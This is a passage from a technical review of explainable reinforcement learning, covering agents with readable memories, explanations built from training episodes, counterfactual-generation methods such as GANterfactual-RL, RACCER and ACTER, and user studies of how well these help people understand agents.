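Neither CLIP nor the language model changes during training. The agent learns only how to process the current image and what to do.

The biggest gain came on a test of recognition memory. The agent watches a stream of objects on a monitor and has to indicate whether each one has appeared before, so it may have to remember up to 50 objects. After 10 million steps, Semantic HELM did far better than the other methods. Two versions of Dreamer, a leading agent that learns a model of its environment, did no better than guessing. Paischer and colleagues estimate that earlier methods needed about a hundred times as many steps, although they couldn't compare final scores because those for the earlier methods were unpublished. Elsewhere the words helped less. On Avalon, a survival game, the agent scored 0.155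 on a scale relative to human players and an agent with no memory scored 0.146, which is not a significant difference. Paischer and colleagues think the game doesn't require memory.

The researchers also used the stored words to find faults. In the recognition test, the agent sometimes stored the same word for two different objects. It stored both objects in one pair as "icon" and both in another as "tuber", so it could not use that memory to tell the new object from the old one. The researchers suspected that the images were too small, and at a higher resolution the agent did store different words for the objects. With an ordinary recurrent network, they would have seen only a lower score.

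An agent can store readable words that don't describe what it saw. In a simple grid task, the agent has to remember whether it saw a ball or a key, and it stored the ball as "miner" and the key as "narrow". It still solved the task, because any two labels work if they are different and consistent. This weakens the paper's argument that meaning matters. Paischer and colleagues replaced the word lookup with an arbitrary one and saw performance drop sharply, but they did so on this same task, where the original words didn't describe the objects either. The drop more likely happened because the arbitrary lookup failed to keep the ball and the key distinct.

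The agent receives the language model's vector from its memory, not the list of words. A person can check which words were encoded, but not what the vector retained or whether the agent used it.

### Showing an episode from training

Helping people understand an agent may not require the agent's own memory. A dataset similarity explanation searches the agent's training for a situation like the current one and plays a video of what the agent did next. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could identify an agent's goal from such videos. Most earlier studies had asked people to predict the agent's next action, even though an agent learns to maximize its reward over a whole episode.

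They trained four agents on Ms. Pacman, an Atari game in which the player eats dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. Energy pills turn the ghosts blue for a short time, and the player can then eat them too. The first agent earned a point for every dot, and the second earned a point for every energy pill and blue ghost. The third earned half a point for each step it survived. The fourth lost half a point for each step, so its best strategy was to die quickly.

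The 100 participants, recruited from a crowdsourcing site, each answered sixteen questions, four for each of four kinds of explanation. For each question, they saw a game state with an explanation, then said which goal they thought the agent was pursuing and how confident they were. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

| Explanation | What the participant saw | Correct goal | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
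|---|---|---|---|
| Training episode | Video of the agent acting from a similar state | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | Text and chart of the rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Next action | Sentence describing the agent's next move | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | Image highlighting what most influences the next move | 22.5% | 3.23 |

With the videos, 44 participants got at least three of their four answers right. About five would do so by guessing, and between five and nine did so with each of the other explanations. Participants who saw the videos also identified every goal more often than chance, from 69.3% of the time for the agent that hunted ghosts to 40.5% for the one that ate dots. Participants often mistook the dot eater for the ghost hunter, and the two agents behave alike much of the time.

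The reward forecast scored 34.9% largely because of one goal. In 50.5% of cases, participants recognized the agent whose goal was to die, because only its forecast had negative numbers. They averaged about 30% on the other three goals. Next-action descriptions did well only for the agent whose goal was to survive (46.5%), perhaps because people assume that a player wants to survive. With saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that the parts of the screen people consider important for a given goal differ from those the network relies on.

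Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Participants rated their confidence in each answer on a five-point scale. The next table combines the two lowest and the two highest points, and gives the share of correct answers with the number of answers in brackets:

| Explanation | Unconfident | Neutral | Confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training episode | 37.8% (37) | 48.9% (92) | 56.8% (271) |
| Reward forecast | 35.2% (88) | 32.6% (132) | 36.7% (180) |
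| Next action | 33.3% (51) | 28.7% (129) | 27.7% (220) |
| Saliency map | 17.5% (97) | 25.2% (115) | 23.9% (188) |

Accuracy rose steadily with confidence only for the videos. Participants were confident or very confident in 55% of their answers about next-action descriptions, but only 28% of those answers were right. They also thought they understood these descriptions almost as well as the videos. The reward forecasts got the lowest rating for understanding but the second-highest accuracy, so ranking the explanations by questionnaire alone would have put them in the wrong order.

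Setting aside the "I'm not sure" answers, the study is good evidence that people can work out an agent's goal from a video of its training. It is weaker evidence that retrieving a *similar* episode helps. A video shows the agent acting for a while, whereas a next-action description gives a single move, from which even an expert could hardly infer a goal. A fairer comparison would be with a random video of the same agent, or a video of what it does next from the current state. If these worked as well, searching for a similar situation would add nothing.

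The agents also did not look anything up, because they were standard deep Q-networks. The video comes from a search outside the agent and may show behaviour that the agent dropped later in training.

### Agents that write their own notes

Agents built on language models differ from other systems because they store and retrieve text, which anyone can read without decoding it. In the ones discussed here, the model's weights stay fixed, so any improvement comes from the stored text. Some agents keep whole episodes, with every observation and action, while others keep critiques. After each task, an agent called ReasoningBank has a model judge whether the agent succeeded, then writes a lesson with a title, a one-sentence summary and up to five sentences of advice.

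The Minecraft agent in *Multimodal Filesystem Memory for Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps screenshots, actions and outcomes in files, and writes notes, plans and reusable procedures that refer back to those records. In one run it noted a sheep on a hillside and planned to return for food. It later enlarged the original screenshot, saw that the animal was a wolf and corrected the note. In another run it traced a death in lava to a saved procedure that had released the sneak key, and disabled the procedure. A person could make the same checks, although the study tested only agents. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the system reached 16 of 24 milestones on the way to killing the game's dragon, compared with 6.3 for the same model without a lasting memory. The system reached 9.7 when it had no access to old screenshots, which suggests that the written notes leave out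 a lot that the agent needs.

### Deleting an entry

One way to check whether a memory affects an agent's actions is to delete or alter it and see whether the agent acts differently. This is easier with stored text than with Blakeman and Mareschal's mountain car agent, which would need retraining. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with four memory systems, 13 language models and nine sets of tasks in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*. They emptied the stored episodes, shuffled their steps or swapped in episodes from unrelated tasks. They also replaced the stored lessons with platitudes such as "Literature contains various genres and styles" or with strings of symbols.

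Emptying or swapping the episodes lowered success substantially on most tasks, while altering the lessons usually made little difference. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a set of 100 trivia questions, the unaltered agent got 53% right, and the versions with altered lessons got between 47% and 56%, which is within the range of chance for so few questions. The ReasoningBank agent, which has only lessons in its memory, did worse on all four groups of web tasks when the researchers removed them, but it did about as well with meaningless symbols as with the real lessons. Someone who read the lessons to learn why the agent succeeded would therefore get a plausible but mostly false explanation.

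These findings have some limits. In the published example of a corrupted lesson, most of the advice is still legible, so a model could have followed it anyway. Zhao and colleagues also mainly measured success, and an agent might act differently but succeed just as often. On some question-answering tasks, even the episodes made no difference, probably because the model already knew enough to answer.

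Su and colleagues found a case where the content of the memory clearly mattered. They gave new agents all, part or none of the memory of an agent that had explored the same Minecraft world, and asked them to find iron, diamond or gold. Only 1 of 12 attempts succeeded with no inherited memory, compared with 11 of 12 with the full memory. Agents whose partial memory ended before the earlier agent had found the ore did no better than agents with no memory. So the improvement came from the record of where the ore lay, not just from having more text in the prompt.

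There is less evidence for agents that learn by changing their weights. Jaunet and colleagues zeroed numbers and Danesh and colleagues pruned branches, but both judged the effect by the score, and neither removed an entry that a person had read and interpreted. No such test of Semantic HELM seems to have been published. A simple one on the grid task would be to change the stored "miner" to "narrow" and see whether the agent walks to the key instead of the ball.

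A deep Q-network has no memory entry to delete when it acts, so researchers have to remove experiences from the data before training. *TREX* (2026) explains that they remove whole episodes rather than single data points because an agent's decision usually results from a sequence of past experiences. In *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024) repeated a study of this kind that Deshmukh and colleagues had published in 2023. They sorted 60 recorded attempts at a seven-by-seven grid world into ten groups, left out one group at a time, trained a new agent on the rest and compared its actions with those of an agent trained on all 60.

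Leaving out a group changed the action on an average of 7.1% of the squares, or three to four out of 49, compared with 8.2% in the original study. The effect ranged from no squares to eight. For six of the ten groups, repeated runs varied by at least as much as the effect, so some of these changes may come from retraining rather than from the missing episodes. Deshmukh and colleagues also reported that people can identify the episodes behind a decision, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues could not support this because the original experiment was too limited.

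They did find partial support for another original claim, that episodes from distant parts of the grid can influence a decision. This is a problem for explanations that retrieve the episode most similar to the current situation, as in the Ms. Pacman study, because that episode may not be the one that influenced the agent's choice.

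## How counterfactual explanations of an agent are generated

A counterfactual describes something that did not happen, so a system has to construct it, whereas explaining a decision with an episode from training only requires finding the right episode. Most methods start from a formula for finding the smallest change to a classifier's input that changes its output. The smallest change is often the wrong one for explaining an agent, so some researchers generate more realistic states, some consider only states that the agent can reach, and others change the agent's past actions instead of the state. These methods are meant to explain the agent to a person, but researchers first test them by computation, for instance by checking whether the agent would really act differently.

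### The smallest change and a car crash

For an input x, a model M and a desired output y′, the classifier formula is

x′ = argmin d(x, x′), subject to M(x′) = y′

where d measures how much the input has changed. If a bank's model rejects a loan application but would accept it with 2,000 euros more income, the explanation is the same application with the higher income. In practice researchers usually minimize a weighted sum of d and a penalty for missing the desired output. For an agent, x becomes the state and y′ becomes another action or another outcome.

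*ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) uses a drawing of a car crash to show that the nearest counterfactual state can be useless as advice. In this version, with numbers added, an agent driving at 30 metres per second in the middle of three lanes runs into a slower car. It would not have crashed had it been in the left lane, or in the right lane at 25 metres per second, because the traffic there is slower. The formula selects the left lane because that alternative changes only one feature of the state, while the other changes two. But a truck had been driving alongside on the left for the previous five steps and pulled ahead only as the crash happened, so the agent could not have moved left without hitting it. The right lane had been free all along and would have been good advice, but seeing this requires looking at the five steps before the crash as well as the crash itself.

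Even if the agent can reach a counterfactual state, the traffic may change by chance before the agent arrives, so that it no longer chooses the action given in the explanation.

The cause of an agent's behavior may also lie outside the state. In their survey, Gajcin and Dusparic describe a driverless taxi that takes a longer route than its passenger expects because it is on its way to pick up someone else. The real reason is the taxi's current goal, so changing the streets or the traffic in a counterfactual would not reveal it. The survey lists five kinds of cause (features of the state, goals, preferences between objectives such as speed and safety, unexpected events and social expectations), and each could explain a single action, a plan or a whole policy, which gives fifteen types of counterfactual. Existing algorithms cover few of these types. They change the state or the actions, and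 none of those described here, including the two by Gajcin and Dusparic, searches for a different goal.

### Drawing a different game screen

Methods that generate counterfactual states are still rare, and Saulières counts five. The first was for agents that play Atari games from the screen. The smallest change that alters a network's output is especially unhelpful for images, because it may be a change to a few pixels that no person would notice. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) therefore wanted the altered screen to look like a real one. In one of their Space Invaders examples, the agent moves left and shoots, but it would move right if one enemy were missing.

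Their method takes a trained agent and splits its network in two. The first part, A, turns the screen s into a list of 256 numbers, z = A(s). The second part, π, turns z into a probability for each action. Several further networks then learn from 25 million steps of the agent's play:

1. An encoder E compresses the screen into 16 numbers, and a generator G redraws the screen from these numbers and the action probabilities. The loss is the squared difference between the two screens, ‖G(E(s), π(z)) − s‖².
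2. On its own, this loss lets the generator ignore the action probabilities, since the encoding may contain everything it needs. A discriminator D therefore learns to predict the action probabilities from E(s), while the encoder learns to make D's predictions as uncertain as possible. The encoding ends up with the parts of the screen that have no bearing on the action, and the generator has to infer the rest from the probabilities.
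3. A second encoder and decoder, E_w and D_w, compress z into 128 numbers. They form what is called a Wasserstein autoencoder, which arranges the compressed points so that small moves between them still correspond to something the agent might produce.

To explain why the agent did not take action a′, the method starts from the compressed version of the current state and uses gradient descent to find

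z_w* = argmin ‖z_w − E_w(A(s))‖² + log(1 − π(D_w(z_w), a′))

The first term keeps the new point close to the original, and the second falls as a′ becomes more probable. The method decodes the point it finds into action probabilities and passes them, with the original E(s), to the generator, which draws the counterfactual screen.

Minimizing the formula strongly favors continuing the search past the smallest change that alters the action, because the second term keeps falling after a′ has become the most probable action. The term falls by 1.6 when the probability of a′ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and by another 2.3 when the probability rises to 0.99. By comparison, the squared distance between two encoded points is at most 4, because all the points have length 1.

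Olson and colleagues also had to choose how strongly to remove information about the action from the encoding. Removing too little produces screens that barely change, and removing too much produces unrealistic ones. A small object such as a bullet covers so few pixels that a network can leave it out and still reproduce the screen almost perfectly, so the researchers made training ignore pixels that were already nearly right.

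A simpler alternative is to take the 25 million recorded screens, keep those where the agent chose a′, and pick the one nearest to the current state. Olson and colleagues used this as a baseline. It always returns a real game screen, but even with so many recordings, that screen is not always close to the original. Their own method produces screens that stay close to the original but may contain errors. More seriously, the method never runs the agent on the finished screen to check that it would choose a′.

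### Translating between actions

Huber, Demmler and colleagues, including Olson, ran that check in *GANterfactual-RL* (2023). They also proposed a simpler method based on image translation, which can turn a horse in a photograph into a zebra while leaving the background unchanged. They group the agent's recorded screens by the action it chose. To explain why the agent moved left instead of right, they translate a screen from the "left" group to the "right" group.

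A generator G receives a screen s and a target action a′ and draws a new screen G(s, a′). A discriminator learns two tasks: to tell generated screens from real ones, and to predict which action the agent takes on a given screen. The generator's loss has three parts:

L_G = L_adv + λ_cls L_cls + λ_rec L_rec

The first part penalizes screens that the discriminator can identify as generated. The second penalizes screens for which the discriminator does not predict a′. The third is the difference between the original screen and the result of translating it to a′ and back, ‖s − G(G(s, a′), a)‖, which discourages changes that have nothing to do with the action. Unlike the earlier method, this one needs only recordings of what the agent did, not access to its network.

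The recordings need cleaning, because an agent visits some screens repeatedly and uses some actions far more than others. Huber and colleagues removed random moves and duplicates and kept equal numbers of screens for each action. When they skipped these steps for one agent, the share of generated screens that produced the target action fell from 59% to 45%.

They compared the two methods on three agents that played Pacman with different rewards and on two Space Invaders agents from the earlier study, one of which could not see its own ship:

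| Agent | Target action chosen, GANterfactual-RL | Target action chosen, Olson and colleagues | Pixel values unchanged, GANterfactual-RL | Pixel values unchanged, Olson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacman, standard rewards | 59% | 28% | 73% | 33% |
| Pacman, rewarded for power pills | 49% | 20% | 70% | 32% |
| Pacman, rewarded for survival | 46% | 20% | 45% | 32% |
| Space Invaders, normal | 70% | 18% | 97% | 89% |
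| Space Invaders, cannot see its ship | 53% | 17% | 96% | 94% |

The Pacman agents have five actions and the Space Invaders agents six, so an agent that moved at random would choose the target action 20% or 17% of the time. With screens from the earlier method, only one of the five agents chose it clearly more often than that. Huber and colleagues suggest that these screens are good at showing which objects are irrelevant, since those stay the same, but not at showing what would change the decision. Saulières reproduces a failed screen that was meant to make the Ms. Pac-Man agent turn left, but Ms. Pac-Man is missing from it.

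GANterfactual-RL is much better, but between 30% and 54% of its explanations are still false, because the agent would not take the stated action. The generator is trained to satisfy a discriminator that imitates the agent, so it also picks up the discriminator's errors. The test may have made both methods look worse than they are. The agents normally receive the last four frames, which show how objects are moving, but Huber and colleagues gave them four copies of the generated frame. A system could easily discard the false explanations and tell the user that it has none for those decisions, since generating a screen takes about a hundredth of a second and checking it takes one pass through the agent's network.

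### States the agent can reach

A generated screen can be realistic, and really change the agent's action, and still show a situation that the agent could never get into. Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, avoid this by searching for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state x to the counterfactual state x′. They score each sequence A on three properties:

- Reachability is the number of actions in the sequence, R = length(A).
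- Fidelity is F = 1 − ∏ p(a), where p(a) is the probability that the agent would choose action a, calculated from its Q-values. It is low when the agent would be likely to follow the sequence of its own accord.
- Stochastic certainty is the probability that the agent chooses the desired action a′ when it arrives. The algorithm estimates it by running the sequence several times in the simulator, because chance events may lead to different states. The score S is 1 minus this probability.

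The algorithm minimizes the weighted sum αR + βF + γS and accepts only states in which the agent does choose a′.

To find the best sequence, it builds a tree with the current state at the root and a branch for every action. In each round it moves down the tree, at each state n taking the action with the highest value of

Q(n, a) + C √( ln N(n) / N(n, a) )

Here Q(n, a) is the average score of the states found so far by taking action a, N(n) is the number of visits to state n, and N(n, a) is the number of times the search has tried a there. The second term is large for rarely tried actions, so the search doesn't settle too early on the first good branch. At the end of the branch, the algorithm tries every action, scores the new states and updates the averages on the way back to the root. After 300 rounds it returns the best valid state.

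Gajcin and Dusparic tested RACCER against GANterfactual-RL on a five-by-five grid where the agent has to shoot a dragon while trees grow back at random, and on a frozen lake where the agent's moves sometimes fail. All of RACCER's counterfactuals were valid and realistic. GANterfactual-RL produced the desired action in 58% of cases on the dragon grid and 46% on the lake, and 24% of its dragon grids broke the rules of the game. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GANterfactual-RL, which was designed for images. It also received the worst possible score for reachability, fidelity and certainty whenever a tree search from the original state did not find its counterfactual state, so its average reachability score of 0.98 mostly reflects these failed searches.

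RACCER's weakness is that it sometimes finds no counterfactual. On the dragon grid, it returned one for about 75% of 500 questions. In 80 of the 123 remaining cases, there was none to find because a well-trained agent would never take the action in question. For example, an agent has no reason to move left if the dragon is in the rightmost column. The search failed in the other 43 cases, or 8.6% of all questions. On the lake, it missed an existing counterfactual for only 5 of 400 questions, or 1.25%. But when the lake agent had received a tenth of the normal training, RACCER found a counterfactual for only 43.5% of questions.

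The fidelity score can be low even for a path that the agent is certain to take. On the grid with ice, the trained agent always crosses because it values the crossing at 7.1 and the detour at 6.6. But softmax, the usual formula for turning values into probabilities, gives the crossing a probability of only 62% if these are the only two options. Multiplying such probabilities over several steps can make the whole path look improbable.

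Requiring counterfactual states to be reachable also excludes some good explanations. Huber and colleagues give the example of a Pacman agent that does not take the shortest path to a pill. When one ghost is removed from the screen and nothing else changes, the agent does take the shortest path, which suggests that it was avoiding the ghost. This explanation is informative even though Pacman may have no way of making that ghost disappear. On the grid with ice, RACCER could not offer the counterfactual about more treacherous ice, because no sequence of moves changes the ice. An unreachable state can help someone understand why an agent acted as it did, but not what to do differently, which was the problem with the left lane.

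### Rewriting the last few actions

RACCER searches forward from the current state, so it can't show how a crash that has already happened could have been avoided. ACTER, a later algorithm by the same researchers, goes back k steps and searches for actions that would have prevented the crash, so its counterfactuals are all upward. The user or developer first supplies a failure function F(s), which is 1 if state s counts as a failure and 0 otherwise. A crash is an obvious failure, but a passenger who dislikes speed could also define driving too fast as one.

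Let the failure occur at step n, let a be the original actions and a* the alternative ones, and let the indicator [a ≠ a*] be 1 where they differ and 0 where they do not. ACTER uses five properties:

1. Validity: F = 0 at the end of the new sequence, when everything outside the agent's control happens exactly as before.
2. Proximity: (1/k) Σ [a ≠ a*], the share of actions that differ. For continuous actions it is the average size of the difference.
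3. Sparsity: Σ [a ≠ a*], the number of actions that differ.
4. Stochastic certainty: the probability that F = 0 when the traffic or the weather varies. Gajcin and Dusparic call this "stochastic uncertainty", although a higher value means that the sequence is more reliable.
5. Recency: Σ i × [a ≠ a*] × 2/(k(k+1)), where i is the number of steps between the action and the failure. Changes shortly before the failure cost less, because people tend to imagine changing recent events.

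The published formula for recency leaves out the factor i, but the results make sense only if it is included. Without it, every sequence that changes one action out of five would score 0.07, whereas the reported averages for such sequences range from 0.09 to 0.31.

In the driving example, suppose that the agent's last five actions were to do nothing twice, speed up, and do nothing twice more. One alternative is to move to the right lane at the second step and slow down at the third. Another is to stay in the middle lane and slow down at the fourth step. Suppose the first alternative avoids a crash in nine out of ten simulations with different traffic and the second in six out of ten:

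| Property | Move right, then slow down | Slow down late |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Yes | Yes |
| Proximity (lower is better) | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Sparsity (lower is better) | 2 | 1 |
| Stochastic certainty (higher is better) | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Recency (lower is better) | 0.47 | 0.13 |

Moving to the left lane is not in the table, because replaying the five steps would show the agent hitting the truck. Of the two remaining options, the first is safer and the second changes less. A weighted sum would select one of them, but ACTER keeps both and lets the user decide.

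It does this with an evolutionary algorithm called NSGA-II. The algorithm starts with random variations on the failed sequence, 50 in the driving task. It creates new sequences by combining parts of existing ones and making random changes, then ranks old and new sequences together. A valid sequence goes in the top group if no other valid sequence is at least as good on every property and better on at least one. The algorithm keeps the best 50, and when it has to choose within a group, it prefers sequences with few similar neighbours. After five generations, the user receives the sequences in the top group.

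Gajcin and Dusparic let an agent drive 1,000 episodes on a simulated highway, of which 247 ended in a crash. They compared ACTER with five baselines that each pick out one important step by a simple rule and try random replacements for the action there:

| Method | Crashes for which it found a way out | Share of actions changed | Stochastic certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTER | 89% | 0.30 | 0.85 |
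| Change the least certain decision | 53% | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Change the action at the highest estimated value | 44% | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Change the action where the choice mattered most | 23% | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| Change the action at the lowest reward | 20% | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| Change the most certain decision | 15% | 0.20 | 0.62 |

ACTER found ways to avoid far more of the crashes than the baselines did, and its solutions held up better when the traffic varied. But it changed an average of 1.5 of the five actions, while the baselines changed exactly one. Since every sequence had at least one change, that average means about half or more of ACTER's sequences changed only one action. So the baselines did badly partly because they picked the wrong step, not only because they were limited to one change. With five steps and four alternatives for each, there are only 20 ways to change a single action, so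 a baseline that tried them all would show how much the evolutionary search adds.

The second task was to grow a tomato plant, which died in 62 of 2,000 episodes. ACTER found a way to save it every time, but the best baseline also did so in 92% of cases, because harvesting earlier was often enough. The certainty results for this task are puzzling. Gajcin and Dusparic write that ACTER's solutions were the most robust in both tasks, but their table gives every method that found a solution a certainty score of 0 in this one. Taken literally, that score would mean that none of the solutions worked in different weather.

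ACTER does not consider whether the agent would ever choose the new actions. Its sequences show how someone could have avoided a failure but don't explain why the agent didn't. ACTER also needs a simulator that can repeat an episode with the same traffic, so it could not analyse a real crash without a good model of the road.

### Doses and throttles

Some agents choose a quantity, such as a dose of insulin, instead of picking from a short list. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, look for a sequence of actions that earns more reward than the original but differs from it as little as possible. They measure the difference as

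D = Σ |a − a′| / (|a| + δ)

where δ is a small number that prevents division by zero. In one example, a simulated patient's blood sugar over an hour earns a total reward of 12.8, and a different series of doses would have earned 13.7 with a difference of 1.13. The system sets a dose every three minutes, so the difference could come from changing each of 20 doses by about 6%, or from more than doubling a single dose. D doesn't distinguish between the two, though a doctor would.

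Dong and colleagues do not search separately for each sequence. They train a new policy to maximize the expected value of

G − λD

where G is the total reward and λ sets the price of deviating from the original actions. The agent receives the penalty at the end of each sequence, and an existing algorithm for continuous actions, TD3, does the rest. They can also impose rules, such as a fixed dose of 0.03 units whenever blood sugar is below 100 milligrams per decilitre. Training then covers only the decisions that the rule leaves open.

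In a simulated moon landing, the method generated ten alternatives for each of 12 test sequences. In 81% of cases, at least one alternative earned more reward than the original. A baseline that ran the original policy again ten times achieved this in 61% of cases, so much of the apparent success does not require a counterfactual policy. Any increase in reward counts, however small. Unlike ACTER, the method also does not hold chance events fixed, so a better result may be due to luck. With a rule that switched the engines off whenever the lander was drifting sideways only slowly, the share of cases with a better alternative fell to 31%. The new policy also has to earn its extra reward without straying too far from the original, and on this test its best alternative offered a better trade-off than the baseline's in only 38% of cases. That rose to 94% when training and testing covered three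 different strengths of gravity.

### Comparing the agent's route with the user's

A higher total reward does not show what was better about the alternative. An agent loses this information when it adds all its expected rewards into one value, and *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) aims to recover it. For example, a robot might go down around a wall, although the way up looks shorter, because there are stairs near the upper route.

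Their solution is to train an extra model, called an influence predictor, for each source of reward c:

U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′)

This is the Q-learning target, except that it includes only rewards from one source and ignores whether they are positive or negative. The predictors learn from the agent's experience during training but do not affect its actions. When a user asks why the agent did not go up, the system simulates the agent's route and a route that starts by going up. It averages each predictor along both routes and turns the largest differences into a sentence, such as one saying that going up leads past the stairs and going down is safer. The user could then block off the stairs if the shorter route matters.

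The maximum in the formula creates a problem, because it treats the agent as always doing whatever brings the most influence from source c. For the stairs, that means walking towards them. On the grid with ice, each step onto the ice loses the agent 1 point on average. The predictor for the ice would be trained as if the agent kept stepping off and on again, so it would learn a value of 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + …, or about 5.3, and make a single crossing look about five times as dangerous as it is. In the small grid worlds that Alabdulkarim and colleagues used, touching a dangerous object ends the episode, so this cannot happen. Even there, a predictor measures the danger within reach rather than the risk the agent is running.

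To test whether the predictors reflect the agent's policy, the researchers combined them to predict its actions. In the grid worlds, these predictions were right 72% of the time, and 83% of the time in states where at least one influence was strong. In Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft, the researchers compared the combined predictors with the agent's own value estimates and found an average error of 3.13% over nine runs. This low error shows that the predictors learned their task well, but almost any way of dividing up the rewards would produce a similar result. This is because the predictors in Crafter learned from the rewards the agent earned under its own policy, and the values of the separate sources of reward under a fixed policy must add up to the total value.

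In *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions*, Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (2023) also force the agent to take a different action, but attach the results to a diagram of its whole policy. Their method, CAPS, groups similar states from up to 500 steps of the agent's behaviour into clusters. It chooses the number of clusters by balancing errors in the estimated values, uncertainty about which action the agent takes in each cluster, and the size of the diagram. Users supply simple descriptions, such as "moving left slowly", and CAPS labels each cluster with those that apply to most of its states. Arrows show the agent's actions and how often each leads to another cluster.

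CAPS then marks as critical the 10% of clusters in which the agent is most certain of its action. In each of these clusters, it makes the agent take a different action, lets it continue as usual, and reports how long the task takes and how likely the agent is to fail. In the mountain car task, for example, the diagram shows that a car high on the left slope and still moving slowly left does not accelerate, needs another 47 steps and has no risk of failure. A user can compare this with what happens if the car accelerates. However, an agent may be certain of its action in a state where the choice makes little difference, so the clusters that CAPS marks may not be the ones where a different action would matter most. Averaging over a cluster can also mislead, because a failure probability of 50% could mean that every state in it is risky, or that half are safe and half are certain to lead to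 failure.

### A bike-sharing system

Researchers have tested most of these methods on games and small grids. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) applies several of them to a simulation based on New York's bike-sharing scheme. The agent moves bikes between five stations so that none runs out. It observes 38 features, including the weather, the type of day and the number of bikes at each station, and chooses where to take bikes from, where to bring them and how many to move.

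The researchers adapted GANterfactual-RL to work with lists of numbers and compared it with RACCER and two new versions of RACCER that use the evolutionary search from ACTER. One of these looks ahead from the current state, and the other changes the agent's past actions. They asked for explanations of 100 decisions:

| Method | Time per explanation | Possible states | Share of features changed |
|---|---|---|---|
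| GANterfactual-RL | Under a millisecond | 82% | 69% |
| RACCER, tree search | 191 seconds | 100% | 31% |
| RACCER, evolutionary search ahead | 35 seconds | 100% | 57% |
| RACCER, evolutionary search of the past | 71 seconds | 100% | 59% |

Of the four methods, only GANterfactual-RL could give a user an explanation immediately, but it first needed more than half a day of training, and 18% of the states it generated were impossible, such as a station containing more bikes than it has room for. The other three methods search the simulator, so they cannot return an impossible state, but even the fastest takes more than half a minute, which may be longer than a user who has just seen a surprising decision will wait.

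All four methods found an explanation for 99% of decisions, but the test was easier than the earlier ones. The agent has roughly 250 possible actions, and the researchers accepted any state in which it would choose a different one, even if it only moved seven bikes instead of eight. They did not test whether the methods can answer questions about a particular alternative, such as why the agent sent bikes to one station and not to another. The explanations are also long. Even the tree search, which made the fewest changes, changed 31% of the 38 features, or about 12, and a person would have to work out which of them changed the agent's decision. Gajcin and colleagues did not test the explanations on people.

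They also had to modify the simulator so that they could return it to an earlier state and try other actions from there. This cannot be done with a real bike network, so the three search-based methods would be only as accurate as the simulator.

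## Whether counterfactuals help people understand an agent

Researchers who generate counterfactuals seldom test them on people. Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, cite a review of almost 120 papers on counterfactual explanations, fewer than 20% of which included such a test. Only a handful of user studies cover reinforcement learning agents, and their results seem to conflict. In several of them, people who had seen counterfactuals were better at identifying a flawed agent, working out an agent's goal or predicting its next move. But when Gajcin and Dusparic asked people how an agent could have avoided a crash, those who had seen counterfactuals did no better than a comparison group, although they felt more confident. None of the agents in these studies learned from the participants' answers.

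### Finding a flaw or a goal

Olson and colleagues tested whether counterfactual screens help people check an agent before using it. They trained two agents that played Space Invaders about equally well, but one could not see its own ship. Sixty people with no expertise in machine learning watched a video of each agent and guessed which one had a malfunction. They then studied 20 screens, half from each agent, with a counterfactual next to each and the differences highlighted, and ticked the objects that the agent seemed to pay attention to. After seeing a chart of their own ticks, they guessed again. Thirty people saw generated counterfactuals, and the other thirty saw the nearest real screen on which the agent chose a different action.

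With the generated screens, the share of people who picked the flawed agent rose from 57% to 90%. With the real screens it fell from 63% to 47%, though a drop from 19 people to 14 could be due to chance. Nobody could name the blind spot after watching only the videos. After seeing the screens, 60% of the group with generated screens and 17% of the group with real ones could. Someone guessing both the agent and the blind spot would be right 12.5% of the time. The real screens often differed from the original in many ways at once, for instance by adding or removing several enemies, so people could not tell which difference mattered.

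Huber and colleagues later tested the method and found that most of the generated screens were not true counterfactuals. The screens still helped participants find the flaw, because the flawed agent's ship did not move on any of them. Olson and colleagues had also used a different setting for this agent to make the changes easier to see, which may have made the two agents easier to tell apart.

Huber and colleagues gave participants the harder task of working out what each of three Pacman agents was trying to do. Participants saw five typical moments from each agent's play and named up to two objects that mattered most to its strategy. Participants earned a point for an agent if they picked the right object and no wrong one. The 30 people who saw no counterfactuals averaged 0.80 points out of 3. The 28 who saw counterfactuals from the older method averaged 1.18, and the 23 who saw counterfactuals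 from GANterfactual-RL averaged 1.65.

Each group started with 30 people. The researchers excluded anyone who never looked at a counterfactual. This rule could not apply to the control group, so part of the gap may come from the other two groups having more attentive people.

The same participants then chose which of two agents should play for them, either to score more points or to survive longer. Counterfactuals made no significant difference to this choice. Huber and colleagues think the choice also requires knowledge of the game. People often assume that an agent that survives longer will score more, but an aggressive agent can earn more by eating ghosts.

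In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025), 70 people had to work out why an agent failed to make coffee in a simulated kitchen. The researchers had removed, moved or blocked an object, and participants chose from 16 answers, each naming an object and what had happened to it. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots. For 37 participants, each snapshot came with a generated image of the state in which the agent would have taken the right action. This group understood the failures significantly better than the rest and reported less mental effort.

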